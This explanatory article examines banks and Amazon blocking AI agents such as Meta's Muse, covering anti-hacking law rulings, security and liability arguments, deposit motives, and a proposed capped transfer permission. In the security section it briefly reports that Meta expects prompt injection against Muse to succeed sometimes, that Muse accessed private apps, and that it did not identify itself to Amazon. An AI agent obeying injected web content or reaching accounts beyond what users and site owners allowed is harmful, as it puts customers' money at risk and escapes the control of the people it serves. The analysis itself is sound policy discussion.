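Unlike Comet, Muse uses a browser that runs on Meta's computers, so when it opens a bank's website, Meta's servers contact the bank's servers directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't relay their traffic through the user's computer "will pose greater risk" under the anti-hacking laws, and adds that greater control by the company could also matter. On these facts, Muse looks closer to Power Ventures than to Comet.

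Meta could reasonably argue that the customer is the one using the virtual machine, wherever it is, because each machine serves one customer and acts on her request. Goldman mentions a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recorder. The court treated the customers as making the copies because they pressed the button, even though Cablevision owned the machines. A court might treat Muse the same way, but copying a film and entering a computer are different acts under different laws.

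A bank might also present better evidence of harm than Amazon did. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for a customer, which the judges found weak and abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns didn't persuade them either. An agent that can send a customer's savings to a stranger is a more serious problem than one that buys the wrong product. No bank is known to have made this argument against Meta in court.

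The phrase "a tool, not a person" could still come up in disputes over lost money, where banks would like courts to treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. But the judges ruled only on access under the hacking laws and expressly left other kinds of liability open, so their decision doesn't settle who pays when Muse misreads a request.

### Security, deposits and the customer relationship

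The banks base their claim to decide this themselves mostly on security and liability. Dimon and his finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, argue that password sharing is unsafe, and RBC's Naim Kazmi and Erica Nielsen add that an agent may go beyond what the customer expects. The evidence for the danger is fairly good. Meta itself expects prompt injection to succeed sometimes, and its staff reported that Muse had accessed private apps. The evidence for actual losses is much weaker, because no bank is known to have publicly reported one.

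Amazon makes a broader claim that banks could easily adopt. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that outside apps should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared Muse to a food delivery app that needs the restaurant's agreement. Restaurants can choose whom they serve, but the comparison is weaker for banks because a bank owes customers the money in their checking accounts, and they can normally tell it where to send that money. The bank's best reply is that it may have to investigate, and sometimes refund, a transfer that goes wrong.

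Critics suspect banks of another motive, which is to protect deposits that pay almost no interest. An agent that compares rates would threaten those deposits. Torsten Slok of Apollo gave the clearest warning about this, though he was worried about banks' funding and wasn't accusing them of bad faith. Several banks are also building their own assistants, which would compete with Muse for the same customers.

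Amazon has been more open than the banks about its commercial reasons for objecting to Muse. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords, but also that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its shopping pages. The first two complaints are about security, while the third is about who influences the customer's choice. A bank that sells credit cards and savings accounts through its app has the same interest in influencing what its customers choose. Goldman says website owners need the power to fend off attacks but will also claim more of it than they need.

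The deposit theory has a weakness, though. Comparing rates requires only read access, which Citi still allows, so an agent with a Plaid feed can tell a customer that her money would earn far more elsewhere. The blocks stop the agent from moving the money for her, but a thief's agent would need to move money too, so a ban on transfers doesn't show whether a bank wants to keep deposits or prevent fraud.

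A narrower permission might work. A bank could let an agent move up to, say, $1,000 a month between accounts that the bank has already confirmed belong to the customer, including one at another bank. A malicious web page couldn't use that permission to pay a stranger, though the agent could still leave the customer short before a bill. A bank worried mainly about theft should find this fairly easy to accept. If it refused even this while moving customers' cash through its own service, the critics' explanation would look much stronger.

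Banks could answer that fast-moving deposits are a public concern as well as a private one. Banks lend out much of the money, and if thousands of agents reacted to the same rumor, a bank might lose its funding in hours. American law already restricts weaker banks' use of brokered deposits, partly because that money leaves quickly. An agent acting in the customer's own name would have the same effect, but no broker would appear in the records. This is a serious argument for rules, but also for having a regulator write them, because each bank profits from slow-moving deposits whether or not they make the system safer.

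Ward expects regulation to result from "a new set of accidents". For now, American customers have some say through their choice of bank, because smaller banks are opening accounts to agents that JPMorgan turns away. Yang writes that this choice "will make a big difference" to people who use Muse or Instinct. Canadians have less choice, because four of the six biggest banks block agents and another limits them.
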